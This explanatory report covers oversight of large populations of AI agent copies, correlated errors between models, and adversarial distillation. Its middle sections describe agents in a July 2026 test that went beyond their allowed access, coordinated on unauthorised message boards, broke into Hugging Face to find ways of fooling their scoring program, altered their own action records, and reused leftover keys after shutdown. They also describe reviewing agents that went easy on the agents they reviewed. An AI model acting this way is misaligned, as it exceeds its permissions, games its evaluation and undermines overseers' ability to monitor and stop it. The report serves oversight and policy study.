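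The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Agent-written code was hard to review, and one shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This is risky, because the paper also cites research in which agents' code passed its tests but didn't work. Interviews can't show how many mistakes the developers missed. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The participants were also experienced, heavy users, so other people may well find oversight harder.

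Limits set in advance suit large populations of copies better than monitoring and review do, because a limit can apply to every copy with no extra work, while monitoring and review take time for each run.

### Reviewing with other models

The best-documented attempt at large-scale automated review came after hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the researchers handled about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

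The investigators couldn't read that much, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, reviewing 3,000 flagged runs a day would cost $900,000 daily, although most ordinary runs are much shorter.

The reviewing agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported false differences between two datasets. The reviewing agents also tended to side with the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a harmless-sounding description, and the reviewing agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

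GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the break-in. METR noticed no case of it lying during the review, but couldn't rule this out. Even so, the investigators thought they couldn't have done the job in the time available without AI. Their experience supports using models to find things for people to check, but gives much less reason to trust a model's verdict that nobody checks.

### How many independent opinions a thousand copies give

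Suppose k copies estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average has a variance of

(σ² / k) · (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With independent copies, the variance would be σ²/k. The k copies are therefore worth only

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| Copies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
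| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so extra copies soon stop helping. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for votes or for reviewers who approve or reject work.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured ρ for three older models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Each model gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting website, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. By the formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Correlations among human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3, according to earlier research that Spiro cites.

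The 0.77 correlation probably exaggerates how far the models share flaws. If two perfect forecasters each give a coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads, both are off by the same amount in the same direction, however it lands. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the questions being unpredictable.

### When different models choose the same wrong answer

Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so it is more useful to look at the questions both get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public sets of multiple-choice results. In the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were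 42 percent and 13 percent.

Models agreed more when they came from the same company, had the same basic design or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when their developers and designs differed. A company that replaces a mixed set of weak reviewers with the best model from each of several developers may therefore gain accuracy but lose some independence between reviewers.

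Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions, then simulated 20 companies that each interview the top quarter of applicants. When each company used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the companies chose applicants at random. Some of those rejected were presumably poor matches whom any sensible recruiter would turn down, but the simulation shows that when companies use similar models, an applicant rejected by one can be rejected by all of them.

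Some wrong answers on multiple-choice tests are more tempting than others, so guessing isn't quite the right comparison. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this by checking how often other models chose the same wrong answer. They tested 38 models, or 703 pairs, on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question.

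They measured how different two models were by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. If compressing two answers together saves a lot of space, the answers share many patterns. On a scale of shared failure where 0 is the level expected by chance, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. Choosing models that differ by this measure might therefore roughly halve the shared failure above chance, but even the most different pairs didn't fail independently. When they compared the meaning of the answers instead, the most similar pairs averaged 0.141 and the most different 0.139, so that measure didn't help.

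These studies compared separate models, and compressed copies of one model should share far more mistakes. In the quantization tests by Dutta and colleagues, the 4-bit versions of Llama 2 70B gave the same wrong answer as the original on about 87 percent of the MMLU questions the original got wrong.

### When models check models

A reviewer that shares an agent's misconception will approve the agent's mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) by having nine models judge whether 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions were right. The judges did not see the correct answers.

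The researchers measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Their measure, CAPA, is

κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the two models would agree if each picked an answer at random according to its own probabilities, and c_exp is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.8 on four-option questions. Unrelated models would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 65.3 percent of the time. If these two agree 75 percent of the time, CAPA is 0.28. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means complete agreement.

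All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Similar models were often more accurate as well, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the small Qwen scored only 41 percent on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama scored 51 percent. A company that uses a large model to review smaller models from the same family can expect similar leniency.

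Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong where its own answers were wrong.

Adding reviewers helps little if they all miss the same faults. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 percent of faults. If their misses were independent, three reviewers together would miss only 0.8 percent. But if half of what each one misses are faults that none of them can recognise, three reviewers would still miss about 10 percent, and so would a thousand. A less accurate reviewer with different blind spots, such as an ordinary program that checks which files an agent opened, can then catch more of the remaining faults than another good model.

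Differences between models also help in training. Goel and colleagues found, across 12 pairs of models, that a strong model gained more from a weaker model's labels when the two were less alike. This is a difficulty for Christiano's scheme, in which copies of a model help train its successor.

### One fault, one repair

Shared faults are at least easier to repair, since replacing one file fixes every copy that runs from it. A thousand different models could have a thousand different faults, and someone would have to find and fix each one. Testers can also pool results from identical copies. The 3 million runs needed to find a one-in-a-million fault can be spread across any of the copies, whereas 100 different models would each need 3 million runs.

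Correlation between copies changes when failures happen, but not their average number. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 0.1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about one fails each day. If they always fail together, none fail on about 999 days out of 1,000, and all of them fail on the remaining day. When people can correct the mistakes afterwards, one shared fault is easier to fix than many separate ones. But a mix of different models is safer if the mistakes can't be undone, or if they do more harm together than separately.

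### The Hugging Face incident

Copies can make correlated errors without any contact, but in July 2026 copies of a model also worked together without permission. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and intended each to work alone. But the agents shared a server that supplied them with software, and on July 8 some began using it to leave each other messages.

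Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 percent of them joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that this was outside their assigned tasks.

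Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked.

The agents coordinated in elaborate ways. An agent whose budget was running low passed its notes to another with the same task and a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. Agents had conventions for claiming a job or telling others to stop. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the rest. METR believes the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. However, the agents sometimes conflicted,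 and METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped.

About 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents often understood each other's very short messages immediately, which METR thinks may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Drexler expected large numbers of agents to make collusion harder and shared training to make it easier. Here shared training seems to have mattered more than the number of agents, although nobody has run the same test with a mixed population of models.

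### Warnings that people saw

OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this behaviour well before the attack, as OpenAI's technical report describes:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | After an alert, responders traced unusual activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
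| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken control of the software server, and took it offline |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed on a rebuilt server |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 19–20 | After another alert, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. People investigated the alerts in June and early July, so an overwhelming number of alarms doesn't explain the failure. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise at the time what the messages between agents meant. Testing any single agent could also have missed the problem, because much of the behaviour depended on agents finding each other.

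OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitor it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company tested the monitor on an incident it already knew about, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor would raise on an ordinary day. Records of agents' actions may also not be fully reliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, METR found small experiments in which agents had made the record differ from what they had done.

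The incident is weak evidence about small students. The research model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The usual safeguards were off because the test was meant to measure the models' full ability. A small student probably couldn't have found the security flaws the attack relied on. It might still learn a habit of unauthorised cooperation from its teacher, and OpenAI now plans to include the models it uses as distillation teachers in its alignment tests.

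### Identifiers

If the system assigned each agent an identifier, overseers could see which agent did what. Many of OpenAI's agents shared a single login for the software server and chose their own names on the message board, so the investigators had to match messages to transcripts to work out which agent had written them. When there are many copies, the identifier should also record which weights file each agent runs, so that people who find a fault can trace every instance and variant that has it.

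Identifiers make an investigation easier but don't prevent misconduct. OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs on July 5 and 6, but agents had a new message board by July 8. Identifiers also need common rules once agents from several organisations interact. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

### Caps on numbers

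A company could cap its number of agents according to how much work people can review. If reviewers can handle 300 flags a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5 percent of runs, the company can supervise about 60,000 runs a day, or 3,000 agents with 20 runs each. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05 percent would allow 30,000 agents. Reid and colleagues list overloaded oversight and agent populations that replicate among the risks of multi-agent systems, and a cap would address both.

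The incident offers only indirect evidence for caps. Fifty-three agents were enough to start the message board, so a cap in the thousands wouldn't have prevented it. A cap on how long each agent works might do more. OpenAI gave its agents different amounts of reasoning and found that those allowed to work longer were more likely to join the message board. But agents are most useful on long tasks, so such a cap would make them less useful.

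### Shutdown that reaches every agent

Agents can start sub-agents, further instances that do part of their work. Stopping an agent should stop its sub-agents too, and a system can do this if it records which agent started which. That wouldn't have been enough in July, because agents mostly delegated work to agents that OpenAI had started separately. OpenAI needed a way to stop everything that used the same model or took part in the same test.

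There is some evidence that a broad shutdown works. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that a model had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why they stopped. Activity then fell sharply, but the remaining agents continued until Hugging Face cut off their access the next day.

The deliberate shutdown took longer. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs shortly after the July 19 alert and reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but it found one more version still running on July 29. A complete shutdown also has to remove the accounts, files and credentials that agents created. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left on the software server and used them to regain control of it.

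OpenAI is building tools to stop tests by workload, type of agent or type of test. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule works only if such alerts are rare, since 3,000 a day at 30 minutes each would take 1,500 hours of work. It also covers only the models OpenAI itself runs.

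## When outsiders train the student

A developer can stop a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't stop a student that another company has trained on the model's answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, defines adversarial distillation as the systematic and unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help build another. The outsider pays for access like any other customer, sends prompts, stores the replies and trains its own model on them. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, points out that the outsider can choose prompts to target specific skills.

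This practice can be very large in scale. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April 2026 that Anthropic had reported over 16 million interactions with Claude by three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, through more than 24,000 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 13 million of these interactions to MiniMax. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treat such use as a breach of their terms of service.

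### Why the safeguards stay behind

A commercial model has safeguards at several levels, but a distiller collects only the model's answers and has little reason to keep the refusals. Some safeguards are separate programs on the company's servers, such as classifiers that screen requests, so a student can't acquire them. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that malicious actors can copy a model's core abilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". The student's maker can still add safeguards.

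Refusing harmful requests doesn't fully protect the teacher's developer either. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives the example of a student that trains on many harmless answers about programming and defensive security. Finding a flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit, so the student may learn to help with attacks that the teacher would refuse to support.

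The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on tests of Moonshot's open-weight model by the British and US governments' AI testing institutes. The model's safeguards did not block requests for help with offensive hacking. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 percent. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards for the test, but the public versions have them on.

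Kimi K3 was much less capable than the leading US models, but it was easier to get help from. Whether it was distilled from them is disputed, so the results show what an open model with weak safeguards can do, but not how much distillation contributed.

### Weights that nobody can take back

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can delete its own copy, change the licence or publish a repaired version, but the copies others have already downloaded keep working, as do any variants made from them.

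Hardware still limits who can run the largest open models. Kimi-K2, an earlier Moonshot model, needs seven H100s just to store its weights in 4-bit form, or about four with half its experts removed. Each advance in compression therefore lets more people run these models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

The teacher's developer can ban the accounts that collected its model's answers, but it can't take back the answers themselves, which can be used to train any number of students.

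### What the accused developers say

According to Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. DeepSeek faced similar allegations over R1 in 2025, which its researchers rebutted.

OpenAI also said in September that people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of a campaign in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. The requests did not necessarily succeed, and OpenAI isn't sure that a single actor was behind them. Moonshot's denial that distillation produced Kimi K3 dates from July, so it isn't a response to OpenAI's September account. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too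 early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

Anthropic accused another Chinese company, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), of using Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

Outside researchers have found suggestive evidence of distillation but no proof. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* describes a 90-question comparison in which Kimi K3 sometimes produced text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model showed no such similarity to Claude. The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Two models can also become alike because both trained on public text that other models wrote.

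The accusations concern a practice that is also common in the United States. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nvidia distilled much of its latest Nemotron models from Chinese open-weight ones. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he began his answer with "Generally AI companies distill". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has defended distillation as an important part of open-source development and warned that restricting it would disadvantage the US.

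### Whether written answers are a poor teacher

Some people doubt that distillation explains much of the Chinese companies' progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that distillation originally meant training a student to match a teacher's full probabilities, whereas today's distillers mostly have only the teacher's text, which contains less information. A stronger teacher also doesn't always produce a better student.

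The amount of text is also small compared with what a model needs to learn language. If each of the 16 million interactions contained 4,000 tokens, they would add up to 64 billion tokens, while Nvidia trained its older 8-billion-weight model on 3.8 trillion. So a distiller still has to train or obtain a capable model before the teacher's answers are of much use.

But DeepSeek's own R1 students learned to reason from written answers alone, using 800,000 prompts, a twentieth of 16 million. For problems with answers that a program can check, it is hard to defend the claim that training on text alone works poorly.

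Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested the argument more directly. They trained small models on the same mathematics questions using imitation of a teacher's written answers, reinforcement learning, or imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone beat imitation alone in almost every case, which supports the sceptics. But the combination beat both.

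Imitation followed by reinforcement learning works well because reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the student produces one. A student that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and gets 16 attempts during training, has a 0.16 percent chance of producing a correct answer to reward. If imitation first raises its success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to 56 percent. Javaheri and colleagues found this pattern in their models. Imitation increased the number of problems a student could solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably. They tested the combination only on models with up to 3 billion weights.

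### OpenAI's two students

In November 2026, OpenAI described an internal study of how much a teacher's hidden reasoning adds. It trained two copies of the same student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from what users normally see, which is the final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's tool use. The other learned from the exact reasoning.

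OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, the further training was reinforcement learning, and the computation was what each student used when answering.

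OpenAI takes the results as a sign that protecting a model's reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills. The results support this for an attacker who can run the student at great length. With shorter runs, training on the visible answers worked at least as well as training on the reasoning. In mathematics, Javaheri and colleagues similarly found that, after reinforcement learning, students trained on material that users can already obtain improved about as much as students trained on full reasoning.

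Developers can also try to make the visible text less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to alter a teacher's output so that it still solves the problem but makes a student trained on it perform worse. In a talk on the paper, a presenter reported that the method lowered a student's accuracy from 62 to about 45 percent while the teacher's stayed at 80 percent.

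The benefit mostly disappeared when Javaheri and colleagues further trained a student with half a billion weights using reinforcement learning. Students that had trained on lightly or moderately altered text almost caught up with one that had trained on unaltered text. Heavy alteration did students lasting harm, but it also cut the teacher's performance by 86 percent. Even the mildest alteration cut it by 10 percent, probably more than a company would accept.

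### How well the new defences work

The companies themselves report the best results for blocking access to hidden reasoning. OpenAI ran an internal test in which automated attackers adapted to the model's responses as they tried to recover its reasoning. Their average success rate for reasoning from an earlier request was 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

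Suppose somebody wanted 800,000 pieces of reasoning and their requests succeeded at the average rates seen in the test. They would need about 1.5 million requests at the old rate and 400 million at the new one, which would be far more expensive and much harder to hide. But real attackers could do better than these averages by putting all their effort into whichever approach works best.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites "early evidence" that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99 percent. A campaign that once gathered 8 million pieces of reasoning would still get 800,000 after a 90 percent cut, as many as the prompts used to train the R1 students. A 99 percent cut would leave it with 80,000.

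Nobody has independently audited the figures, which cover only Anthropic's own platform, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Distillers may have turned to other providers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic also doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

The defences sometimes block ordinary customers. Anthropic says its filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, but that could still mean up to a million in every billion harmless ones. Since September 24, it has charged for some blocked requests, so legitimate customers can pay for answers they don't receive. The company says it has also given up trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

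Neither company's figure measures how capable the resulting students are. If OpenAI's study of two students is a good guide, a large cut in stolen reasoning could reduce a student's capability by much less.

### Why RAND expects distillation to continue

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (September 2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentives for distillation, even if they make it much more expensive or the students much worse. Suppose a company could produce good training data itself for $100 million, or get similar data from a rival's model for $1 million. If defences raised the second price tenfold, the company would still save $90 million by distilling. These figures are invented, but the argument holds for any large gap between the two costs.

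Distillers can also get a model's answers without querying it themselves. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies have bought records of other people's conversations with the models, which is hard to prevent because the conversations come from legitimate accounts.

Defences could be worth having even if they only delay a copy. The British institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading ones, so a delay of a few months would be a substantial part of that lead. RAND concludes that broader policy tools might also be needed.

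In 2026, both houses of the US Congress heard evidence about distillation, and the US government accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model to make Kimi K3. China rejected the American claims about distillation and threatened countermeasures if the US used them to "contain" Chinese AI development. After Anthropic's accusation against Z.ai, The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reported that a US government centre had judged Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to be the open-weight model most capable at hacking.

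### Students below the compute thresholds

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need the strictest oversight. Distillation weakens this approach because a student trained with far less compute than the threshold can gain abilities from a teacher trained with far more. In the example below, a student with 32 billion active weights first trains on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, then on 64 billion tokens from a teacher with 200 billion active weights.

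| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student on ordinary text | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Training it on the teacher's answers | 0.012 × 10²⁴ |
| Running the teacher to write those answers | 0.026 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the teacher (assumed) | 300 × 10²⁴ |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act's preamble includes the computation used to generate synthetic data in that total, but in this example that adds less than 1 percent. The student's total stays below a third of the threshold unless regulators also count the training of its teacher. The European Commission could still designate the student as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities.

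Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties, as a rule of thumb, if its changes use more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the student in the table had started as another company's open model, this threshold would be about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 80 times the compute needed to train on the teacher's answers. Quantizing a model takes even less. A company could therefore change a model's abilities or weaken its refusals without becoming a provider by this test.

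California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. On a natural reading, a pruned or quantized version of a frontier model is still a frontier model, because the original's training compute counts toward its total. The total for a distilled student with its own weights includes only the compute used to train the student, however much it learned from its teacher.

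The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered a student distilled from a frontier model if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. Even this clause might not cover the student in the table, whose compute would cost about $4 million with H100s at $2 an hour running at 40 percent of their maximum speed. Legislators later amended the Act to bring it closer to California's law, so the 2025 wording shows how a law can address distillation but shouldn't be read as New York's current requirements.

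A rule about distilled students also requires evidence of which model was the teacher, and the accusations against Moonshot show that this is hard to establish. A rule based on tested abilities doesn't require that evidence. The British and US institutes could measure Kimi K3's hacking skills without knowing where they came from. For an open-weight model, such a test is most useful before publication, while the developer can still withhold the weights.
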